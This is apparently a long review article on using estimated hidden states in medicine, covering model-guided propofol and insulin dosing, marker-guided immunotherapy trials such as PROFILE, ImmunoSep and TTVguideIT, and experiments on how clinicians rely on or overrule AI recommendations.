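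A patient who has received a muscle relaxant cannot move if the anaesthetic is too light, so the anaesthetist has to rely on blood pressure, heart rate and brain-wave monitors. If the drip comes loose under the surgical drapes, the pump may continue to display an adequate concentration while propofol leaks into the sheets, because the software calculates the level from the dose pumped and cannot detect whether the drug reached a vein.

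### Automated insulin and the dose still acting

Automated insulin delivery has much better trial results. A sensor under the skin reports glucose about every five minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump. The software also estimates active insulin, the unmeasured amount of earlier doses that has yet to take effect.

The estimate prevents a dangerous mistake. Take an invented patient whose glucose is 240 milligrams per decilitre and falls by 40 for each unit of insulin. Three units would bring it down to 120. But if two units from an earlier dose have yet to act, giving another three would take it to 40, low enough to cause confusion or a seizure. The software should give only one unit. (The example ignores food that the patient is still digesting.)

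Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomized 168 people to either an automated insulin system or a pump and sensor they managed themselves. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

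A more recent trial extended this to type 2 diabetes. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, followed 319 people who were already using insulin for 13 weeks:

| Outcome | Automated, start to end | Control, start to end | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in glucose range | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% | 14 points (11 to 17) |
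| Glycated haemoglobin | 8.2% to 7.3% | 8.1% to 7.7% | −0.6 points (−0.8 to −0.4) |

Glycated haemoglobin reflects average glucose over roughly three months. Like an antibiotic target, it is a surrogate, but it is much better supported. A large American trial published in 1993 showed that intensive glucose control in type 1 diabetes reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Researchers can therefore learn something useful about long-term health from a 13-week trial of a new insulin pump, though the evidence is less straightforward for type 2 diabetes.

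### How much fast feedback explains

The speed of feedback may explain why dosing by an estimated drug level worked for propofol but failed for antibiotics. With propofol, a measured response corrects the estimate within minutes. With antibiotics, a doctor may wait two days for another assay and longer for signs that the infection is clearing, and it might have cleared anyway.

An estimate of active insulin is valuable because feedback on each dose is slow. The glucose sensor reports within minutes, but rapid-acting insulin under the skin takes about an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so if the software waited until glucose readings showed that a dose was too large, the correction could come too late.

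Feedback alone cannot explain the trial results either, because the control patients in both insulin trials had glucose sensors and still did worse. The automated systems also adjusted doses frequently, including while people slept, and accounted for earlier doses. The trials do not show how much of the benefit came from the estimate of active insulin. To find out, researchers could compare the full system with one that adjusts just as often but uses a cruder limit on repeated doses.

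With propofol, by contrast, anaesthetists who control the infusion by hand see the same responses as those who use a model-controlled pump, and their patients do about as well. This fast feedback seems to make the estimated drug level safe to use, but it also reduces the need for the estimate.

Right Dose Right Now is another exception, because its software improved ciprofloxacin exposure without an assay to correct its estimates. Standard doses were so far below the trial's threshold that even a rough estimate was enough to show that the dose should be higher. An estimate can therefore improve drug levels without fast feedback if usual practice is far enough off target.

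Faster assays would probably help antibiotic dosing, and Ates and colleagues suggest sensors that measure drug levels continuously, which would let doctors correct the level within hours. Doctors would still need to know which level to aim for. A trial that compares recovery at different target levels would answer that more directly than another trial that only counts how many patients reach the current target.

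## Trials of treatment guided by an estimated immune state

If an antibiotic level is too low, a doctor can raise the dose and check the level with the next assay. Immune activity is harder to manage because no reference assay covers its partly independent functions. *Monitoring of the Forgotten Immune System during Critical Illness* explains how a patient with sepsis can be inflamed and immunosuppressed at once. Injured tissue and reactivated viruses keep stimulating the innate immune system, which exhausts it. Lymphocyte counts stay low, and monocytes carry less HLA-DR, the molecule they use to display fragments of microbes to other cells.

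Misjudging a patient's immune state can also do more damage than misjudging a drug level. A 30% error in an estimated antibiotic level leads to a dose that is somewhat too high or too low, but a doctor who mistakes a suppressed immune system for an overactive one will suppress it further. *Corticosteroids in immunocompromised ICU patients with pneumonia* raises this concern about steroids in patients with little immune reserve.

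Some hospital records suggest that steroids may help patients who look immunosuppressed, although the obvious rule would be to withhold steroids from them. *Sepsis Endotypes Defined by Lymphocyte Thresholds and Inflammation Inform Precision Immunomodulation* covers patients with few lymphocytes and little inflammation. Among those short of CD4 T cells, 84.4% of patients given steroids survived, compared with 75.6% of those not given them. *Lymphopenia and elevated NLR identify patients with septic shock who may benefit* also links a low lymphocyte count to apparent benefit from steroids. Doctors chose who received the drugs, so neither result proves that steroids helped. But given both results, it is risky to infer the right treatment from the name of an immune state.

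Randomised trials can test such rules. The trials below used laboratory markers, such as gene activity or the amount of a virus in the blood, as indicators of the immune state. None used a curve inferred from routine readings, such as the COVID-19 model's curve of immune activity.

### A T-cell signature in Crohn's disease

Between 17% and 25% of people with Crohn's disease need bowel surgery within five years of diagnosis, and doctors cannot predict which ones. Researchers found a pattern of gene activity in CD8 T cells that was associated with the later course of the disease and seemed to reflect how exhausted the cells were. They then developed a test that infers this pattern from 17 genes in whole blood and classes patients as high or low risk. In two further groups of patients, those classed as high risk later needed stronger treatment more often than those classed as low risk.

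The PROFILE trial tested whether doctors should use this result to choose the first treatment. *A biomarker-stratified comparison of top-down versus accelerated step-up treatment* (Noor, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 386 newly diagnosed adults in the UK. Half received "top-down" treatment, with infliximab and another immunosuppressant from the start. The other half received "step-up" treatment, in which doctors added that other immunosuppressant after a first flare and infliximab after a second. All patients had the blood test beforehand, and the researchers randomised them separately within the high-risk and low-risk groups. Neither patients nor doctors knew the test result.

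The main outcome was remission through week 48 without surgery or further steroids. Noor and colleagues had planned the trial around large differences between the risk groups:

| Patients | Remission with step-up | Remission with top-down | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, expected | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Low risk, expected | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Everyone, observed | 15% | 79% | 64 points |

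The test of the marker is the interaction, which is the gain in one risk group minus the gain in the other. Noor and colleagues expected 30 points and found 1, with a 95% interval from −15 to 15. The interval excludes an interaction as large as they had planned for, but not a small one. A small one would hardly matter to a patient. The average gain was 64 points and the groups were about equal in size, so even an interaction of 15 would leave a gain of about 56 points in the group that benefited less.

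The developers had reasoned that patients with the worst prognosis would benefit most from early treatment. This reasoning can fail even if the prognosis is correct, because a treatment may help everyone equally or work poorly in the most aggressive disease. In PROFILE, the marker failed both to guide treatment and to predict prognosis, despite its good record in earlier patients. High-risk and low-risk patients flared or needed surgery equally soon.

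Noor and colleagues are unsure why. The blood test may have inferred the T-cell pattern inaccurately, or unknown differences between patients may have biased the earlier studies. Doctors in PROFILE also monitored patients more closely and escalated treatment sooner than in ordinary practice, which could explain the result. The earlier studies had judged the course of the disease by when doctors escalated treatment, and any marker validated this way may stop working when doctors' decisions change.

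The case for early infliximab is strong, but the 64-point difference overstates the gap between the groups at the end of the year. Step-up patients who flared could recover after stronger treatment but still counted as failures. At week 48, 78% of top-down patients and 74% of step-up patients had few or no symptoms. Doctors also knew which treatment each patient was receiving. The results for surgery and bowel healing are more convincing. The top-down group had one abdominal operation and the step-up group had ten. Among patients whose bowels were examined, 67% of the top-down group and 44% of the step-up group had no ulcers, or 60% and 45% when Noor and colleagues counted only videos scored by central readers.

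The test's manufacturer helped fund the trial, and several of the researchers held shares in the company. Their conclusion that the test was not clinically useful is more credible because it went against their financial interests.

### Why an interaction needs more patients

PROFILE randomised patients within marker groups, which is the most direct way to test whether a marker is predictive. The disadvantage is the number of patients it takes. Suppose a trial divides *N* patients equally between two treatments and two marker groups, and outcomes vary by the same standard deviation *σ* in each. The main effect compares two groups of *N*/2 patients. The interaction compares four groups of *N*/4, and each adds its own chance error:

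$$SE_{main}=\sqrt{2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N},\qquad SE_{interaction}=\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. PROFILE's results fit this closely, with an interval 15 points wide for the main effect and 30 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect means halving its standard error, which takes four times as many patients.

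PROFILE could manage with about 400 patients because its designers expected such a large interaction. Effects on survival are usually much smaller. Take an invented sepsis drug that lowers the death rate from 35% to 30% on average. A trial needs about 2,750 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The number needed to detect the interaction depends on how unevenly the benefit is spread:

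| Deaths prevented per 100, marker high | Deaths prevented per 100, marker low | Interaction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 2,750 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 points | 11,000 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 points | 44,000 |

The first row is encouraging for developers, because a trial of a marker that identifies all the patients who benefit need be no larger than a trial of the drug itself. A marker is also most useful in this case.

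Errors in the estimated state further increase the number of patients needed. If software puts one patient in five into the wrong marker group, the observed interaction shrinks to 60% of the true one, because each group includes patients who belong in the other. The trial then needs nearly three times as many patients. Improving the estimate before the trial may be far cheaper than recruiting the extra patients.

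### Opposite treatments for two immune states in sepsis

The ImmunoSep trial, reported in *Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and colleagues, 2025), used two blood markers to choose between drugs with opposite effects. It enrolled patients in six countries who had sepsis from pneumonia or a bloodstream infection. The trial classed a patient's immune response as overactive if ferritin, a protein that rises in extreme inflammation, was above 4,420 nanograms per millilitre. It classed the response as suppressed if ferritin was lower and the patient had fewer than 5,000 HLA-DR molecules per monocyte. It randomised the overactive group to placebo or anakinra, which blocks the inflammatory signal interleukin-1, and the suppressed group to placebo or interferon-gamma, which stimulates monocytes.

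Under this rule, a patient with both very high ferritin and very low HLA-DR counts as overactive and can receive only the drug that dampens inflammation. That may be the right choice, but the trial did not test it.

The main outcome was whether a patient's average SOFA score on days 2 to 9 was at least 1.4 points below the starting score. Death counted as the worst possible score, 24.

| Outcome | Marker-guided drug | Placebo |
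|---|---|---|
| Organ function improved, all patients | 46 of 131 (35.1%) | 26 of 145 (17.9%) |
| Improved, overactive group | 12 of 25 (48.0%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
| Improved, suppressed group | 34 of 106 (32.1%) | 22 of 122 (18.0%) |
| Died within 28 days | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Died within 90 days | 68.7% | 67.6% |

The difference in organ function was 17.2 points (interval 6.8 to 27.2). Neither patients nor the staff treating them knew who received the active drug, so this is good evidence that the drugs helped in the first nine days.

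It is much less clear that they saved lives. The small advantage at 28 days could easily be due to chance, and it had disappeared by day 90. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises the full results, gives a 90-day interval from about 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 12 more. In CHEST Physician's *Precision immunotherapy for sepsis improves early organ dysfunction study shows*, lead investigator Giamarellos-Bourboulis cautions against reading too much into the mortality results, because the trial was designed to detect changes in organ function. If the 28-day difference is real, confirming it would take about 2,000 patients.

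The trial also can't show that the markers picked the right patients. The researchers excluded 355 of the 672 people they screened because neither marker was abnormal enough. The protocol, *ImmunoSep (Personalised Immunotherapy in Sepsis)*, explains that tailored treatment requires a well-defined immune state. Excluding these patients makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the drugs can work at all. But interferon-gamma might have helped them just as much, in which case measuring HLA-DR would not help doctors decide who should get it.

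Some indirect evidence suggests that patient selection matters for anakinra. Critical Care Reviews notes that blocking interleukin-1 did not help in earlier trials of unselected sepsis patients, but a later reanalysis linked it to lower mortality in those with signs of macrophage overactivation. Researchers could test whether selection also matters for interferon-gamma by randomising patients with normal markers to the drug or placebo at the same hospitals. Giving interferon-gamma to patients with extreme inflammation would be much harder to justify, so a complete test of both drugs in all groups is unlikely.

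Immune states also change quickly. Among the 125 patients with repeated blood samples, the abnormal marker improved by a preset amount in 78.0% of those on active treatment and 48.5% of those on placebo, who received neither drug. *Dynamic trajectories of sepsis-induced immunoparalysis* argues that doctors need to measure the marker while the immune state is still reversible. A single test on admission could lead a doctor to stimulate an immune system that has already recovered.

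Haemorrhage was a serious adverse event in 5 of 106 patients on interferon-gamma and none of the 122 on placebo, and anaemia was more common with anakinra. The Bottom Line's *Immunosep*, an appraisal by clinicians, notes that evidence for the cut-offs is thin and that availability of HLA-DR tests is limited. The immunologist Mihai Netea, one of the investigators, estimates in Radboudumc's *Immunotherapy works for sepsis thanks to smart patient selection* that the two immune groups make up about a quarter of all sepsis cases. The investigators plan larger trials in these patients.

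### Tacrolimus dosing by a harmless virus

Transplant doctors have tried to estimate how suppressed a patient's immune system is by measuring torque teno virus, which infects most people and causes no known disease. Its level in the blood tends to be higher when the immune system is weaker. In earlier observational studies, kidney recipients with a high viral load had more infections, and those with a low load had more rejection.

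*A multicentre, patient- and assessor-blinded, non-inferiority, randomised and controlled phase II trial* (Haupenthal, Rahn and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of TTVguideIT, which tested tacrolimus dosing guided by the load of this virus. The trial recruited 260 stable, low-risk kidney recipients at 13 European centres, starting four months after the transplant. In the virus-guided group, doctors measured the load every six weeks. They lowered the target trough for tacrolimus by about 2 nanograms per millilitre if the load was too high, and raised it by the same amount if the load was too low. In the control group, doctors used their centre's usual tacrolimus target.

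The target range for the virus shows how provisional the measurement is. Earlier research in Vienna suggested a load of 6 to 8 on a logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times as much virus. Haupenthal and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 7.6 so that the shares of past samples above and below the range were more equal. Only 21% of the Vienna samples fell within this new range. They then subtracted 1.4 from both limits, a 25-fold difference in the amount of virus, because the commercial test used in the trial gave lower readings than the Vienna laboratory's own test. A hospital that used one test with the range set for the other would give many patients the wrong dose.

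MedUni Vienna's *Biomarker-guided immunosuppression following kidney transplantation successfully tested* (2026) reports that 35% of the virus-guided group and 38% of the control group had an infection, rejection, loss of the graft or death over nine months. The trial met its goal of showing that virus-guided dosing was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. With about 130 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 15 points better to 9 points worse.

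Patients in the virus-guided group took less tacrolimus, and biopsies after a year showed similar rates of rejection in both groups. Infections did not fall significantly. The combined outcome differed by 3 percentage points between the groups, well short of the drop from 40% to between 20% and 30% that Haupenthal and colleagues had hoped for. CORDIS's *Using a virus to optimise the use of immunosuppressive drugs* nevertheless suggests that the method could prevent thousands of infections and rejections every year, which a later trial would still have to show.

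The result is useful for patients who want to take less tacrolimus, but stable, low-risk patients may be able to manage on a lower dose without a virus test. A third group with a lower fixed target would have tested this, much as a higher standard dose would have helped in the ciprofloxacin trial.

The viral load's slow response to dose changes may also have limited the method. *Immune Monitoring Goes Viral* cites a study of 48 kidney recipients in which the viral load had not detectably changed one month after the dose of tacrolimus or a related drug was adjusted, but had changed after two months. With measurements every six weeks, a doctor might adjust the dose again before the viral load had fully responded to the first change.

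### Randomising the use of a marker

TTVguideIT randomised whether doctors used the marker at all. This design measures what a hospital could gain from buying a test, including the effects of delays, mistakes and ignored results. However, it can also show a benefit when the marker itself is useless.

The invented markers A and B from the first section show how. The drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients whether marker A is high or low. With marker B, it prevents 20 when the marker is high and none when it is low. These are the deaths per 100 patients under four ways of using the drug:

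| Who gets the drug | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35 | 35 |
| Patients with a high marker | 30 | 25 |
| Half the patients, chosen by coin toss | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone | 25 | 25 |

Marker A does no better than chance, and guiding treatment by it results in 5 more deaths per 100 patients than treating everyone. Guiding treatment by marker B gives the same result as treating everyone but uses half as much of the drug. A trial that compared marker-guided treatment with no drug would favour both markers. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare marker-guided treatment with treating everyone or with treating the same number of patients chosen at random.

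This problem affects the interpretation of GUIDE-IBD, a trial of people with Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis who were starting infliximab at three German university hospitals. In one group, a board of experts used several molecular markers to advise on treatment, and the other group received standard care. *Superior IBD control achieved with biomarker-guided therapy standard care* (KIMS Online, 2025) reports that 55.3% of the marker-guided group had comprehensive disease control at week 52, compared with about a quarter of the standard group. The Hospitalist reports that Florian Tran, presenting the trial at a conference, said it was the first in these diseases to base decisions on signatures of several markers.

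The difference is large enough to deserve attention, particularly because it concerns the disease itself and not just a drug level. But patients in the marker-guided group had both the molecular data and the advice of an expert board, which might have changed doses or switched drugs sooner even without the markers. Adding a third group of patients, with a similar board that saw only the usual clinical information, would separate the effect of the markers from that of the experts.

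NORDTREAT, a trial in newly diagnosed bowel disease, has a more serious version of the problem. According to its registry record, reproduced by Syfrah, researchers randomly assign whether doctors have access to a patient's protein signature. If they do and it indicates high risk, the patient receives top-down treatment. Given the results of PROFILE, high-risk patients with Crohn's disease would probably do better on this treatment than similar patients on standard care even if the signature were useless. To show that the signature is useful, the researchers would also need to know how low-risk patients fare with top-down treatment.

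### Signatures that still need a trial

Many other immune markers have been tested only on stored samples. Several research groups have used gene activity in blood to sort patients with sepsis into subtypes, hoping to learn who should receive steroids. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis*, Scicluna and colleagues (2025) combined three such systems into one with three subtypes, CTS1 to CTS3.

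*Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review, compares evidence from two kinds of data on whether the effect of steroids differs by subtype. In records of ordinary care, steroids appeared more favourable in CTS3 than in CTS1, with an interaction odds ratio of 0.20 (interval 0.06 to 0.66). In VANISH, a randomised trial of the steroid hydrocortisone against placebo, the interactions were not statistically significant. Patients with CTS2 died more often in VANISH, with an odds ratio of 5.76. Like marker A, CTS2 forecasts death but has not so far been shown to identify who benefits from steroids.

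The VANISH analysis is weak evidence against a link because it had only 176 patients. Dividing them among three subtypes and two treatments leaves an average of 29 per group, enough to detect only a very large interaction.

In 2025, a consortium led by Purvesh Khatri's group at Stanford published another framework, which scores the disturbance of myeloid cells, such as monocytes, separately from that of lymphoid cells, such as T cells. Two scores describe patients who are both inflamed and immunosuppressed better than a single scale from low to high. Both scores were linked to severe illness and death. In data from past randomised trials, they were also linked to differences in mortality among patients given steroids or anakinra, so they might separate patients whom these drugs help from those they harm. As with the CTS subtypes, the next step is a steroid trial that measures the scores before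 randomisation and fixes the cut-offs in advance.

In cancer, COMPASS estimates the immune state of a tumour to predict whether the patient will respond to checkpoint inhibitors, which include anti-PD-1 drugs. Zitnik Lab's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026) announced the model's publication in July. According to ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs*, the model condenses the activity of nearly 16,000 genes in a tumour sample into a few dozen named immune concepts and bases its prediction on them. Doctors can therefore see which concepts drove a prediction, but a concept's score may not measure what its name suggests.

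The researchers trained COMPASS on 10,184 tumours of 33 types, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI model improves prediction of immunotherapy response across multiple cancers* (2026). They then tested it on 1,133 patients in 16 groups, all treated with checkpoint inhibitors, by leaving out one group at a time and predicting its responses from the others. This was a demanding test because the groups differed in cancer type, drug and laboratory method. Labmedica's *Interpretable AI tool improves prediction of immunotherapy response* reports that COMPASS outperformed the best existing method by nearly 10% on average.

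All 1,133 patients received a checkpoint inhibitor, so the test provides limited evidence about choosing treatment. Consultant360 reports that predicted responders with urinary tract cancer lived longer than predicted non-responders, but they might also have done so if both groups had received chemotherapy. The predictions of response are more informative than the survival result because tumours rarely shrink without treatment. However, a tumour that shrinks with a checkpoint inhibitor might also have shrunk with another drug.

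Researchers may be able to test this without recruiting new patients. Some past trials randomised patients to a checkpoint inhibitor or chemotherapy, and tumour samples from before treatment may still be available. A team could fix one version of COMPASS and its cut-off, score the samples without knowing the outcomes, and check whether the checkpoint inhibitor's advantage over chemotherapy was larger in predicted responders. The team would need large trials or several pooled together, for the same reason that 176 patients were too few in VANISH.

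## How clinicians use and overuse inferred values

In PROFILE, neither doctors nor patients knew the result of the blood test, so the trial tested the marker but not how doctors would use it. On a ward, doctors see the estimate and must decide how much to rely on it. They can err by relying on it too much or by dismissing a good estimate.

A high rate of agreement between doctors and a model reveals neither error, because doctors should agree with the model when it is right. Researchers therefore look separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, and compare doctors' decisions with and without it. In this invented experiment, the model is right in 80 of 100 cases:

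| Doctors | Correct decisions when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct decisions when it is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without the model | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Mostly ignoring it | 58 | 14 | 72 |
| Always following it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Relying on it too much | 76 | 6 | 82 |

The doctors who rely on the model too much have the highest total, although they make 14 mistakes instead of 6 when the model is wrong. A study that reported only the total would not show these extra mistakes. The total also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong in more than about 38% of cases, as might happen at a hospital with different patients, the same doctors would do worse with it than without it.

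### Following wrong advice

The newest of these experiments shows why comparing against doctors who don't see the model's output matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggested diagnoses on screen in only about half. The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 62.3% without them.

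When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. So doctors would often have made the same mistake unaided, and only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to overreliance. The odds ratio was 2.08, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 5.19, which is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a lot. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The doctors working without the assistant also could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the gain in accuracy.

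In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used a closer match to a hidden state, a patient's "drug sensitivity". They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors and gave each one 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants chose whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

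| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, less sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate in experiment 1. Because they treated more of the supposedly sensitive patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor who compared these totals would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare recovery rates between the treated patients in each group.

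Even that comparison was hard for one doctor to make, because a typical doctor treated only about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance about one time in six. The doctors also had no reason to suspect the labels, since the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Some deference was therefore reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge.

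The ratings in experiment 2, where the drug did nothing, are much harder to defend. Each doctor saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at about the same rate, but on average the doctors still rated the drug as moderately effective. Because people tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group of doctors worked without labels, only the 20-point gap between the two ratings can be attributed to the AI, not the whole overestimate.

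In experiment 1, doctors' general attitude to AI and their view of this system's reliability had no detectable influence on whom they treated, so asking about their trust did not identify which doctors were at risk.

AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it, and that those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free answers. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

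### Safe and unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors resisted bad advice much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, the doctor then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, chose the doses again and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had designed four of each doctor's six recommendations to be safe and two to be unsafe.

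The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a second opinion. The higher figure is generous, because doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, and a senior colleague may not be available at night.

A good model rarely gives unsafe advice, so most of the advice doctors reject would be safe. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 8 of those 10, but also 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. This would not necessarily harm patients, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, and a doctor who rejects a safe dose may choose another that is just as good. But a hospital could not expect the full benefit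 of a superior model if its doctors overruled it this often.

Such reluctance is common. Medical Economics describes an article reporting that about 75% of studies on the topic find "algorithm aversion", in which people override advice from software even after being told it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

Festor and colleagues accept that the 83% probably overstates how well doctors would catch a real model's mistakes, because the unsafe doses were extreme. One recommendation was to raise the vasopressor sharply in a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and a doctor could see from the monitor that this was wrong.

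Less obvious errors are harder to catch. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. A hospital would not tolerate an error rate nearly that high, but the radiologists could have checked each suggestion against the mammogram.

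### Explanations as a safeguard

Explanations did not stop a biased AI model from lowering clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The trial is the best-known test of whether explanations help doctors recognise bad advice, as developers have often hoped. Clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomised 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model.

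Another 2023 experiment tested whether explaining an AI's recommended dose affects what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's dose, or an AI's dose with a list of the most important inputs. Seeing the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour on average, compared with 85 when the explanation was included. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than the other doctors did.

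Later work has mostly agreed. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their doctors and found that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations, or significantly more at the monitor or the chart. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the relevant parts of the image, but the further gain was not significant.

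Qian and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation, a curve generated by pharmacology equations. These experiments do not show how doctors would respond to such a curve. A doctor who knows pharmacology might notice that a curve is implausible, which a list of inputs would not reveal. But if the equations leave out bacterial infection, the curve can be plausible and still wrong for a patient who has one.

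### Loss of skill

Doctors can overrule a bad estimate only if they keep the skill to recognise it. The main evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at Polish clinics found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced such software and in 22.4% of those performed without it afterwards.

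The study was observational, and more than the software had changed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the software was off.

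A later study followed doctors after the software was taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

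| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient differences, neither group's rate had changed significantly from before to after. For the experienced doctors, the interval puts the final rate between about 23% and 31%, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it. If they were not relying on it, they had little opportunity to lose their skill.

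Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using the software in some examinations but not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A temporary habit of looking less carefully could explain both results.

The evidence on finding polyps applies only loosely to estimating drug levels, which is not a visual skill. In Leuven, doctors had chosen the wrong tacrolimus dose for most earlier patients, which suggests that they had little skill at fine-tuning doses for software to erode. Recognising when a recommended dose is absurd is a more valuable skill, and new doctors may never acquire it if they have only ever approved the software's doses.

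### What is different about a hidden state

Most of these experiments concern a diagnosis, an image or a dose, which a doctor can compare with something visible. A hidden state raises three further concerns, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Concern | Basis |
|---|---|
| Doctors defer more when they cannot check an output | Research on other tasks |
| A smooth curve on a screen passes for a measurement | Argument |
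| Trust in an estimate reduces the assays that would expose its errors | Argument |

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the contrast between the sepsis simulation, where the monitor showed that the advice was bad, and the drug-sensitivity experiment, where doctors could check the label only by keeping count of their own results. No bedside reading would show that an estimate of immune activity was wrong. CRP is a weak check because it is one of the COVID-19 model's inputs, so the two will often agree even when the estimate is wrong.

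The concern about curves is plausible because intensive-care monitors display heart rate and blood pressure as continuous lines. A curve of estimated drug level next to them looks like another sensor reading, even if the last blood sample is three days old. The experiments described above used labels, doses and diagnoses, so they did not test this concern. Researchers could test it by showing doctors the same estimate as a smooth curve, a curve with dots marking measured levels, or a single number, and counting how many ask for a blood test before changing the dose.

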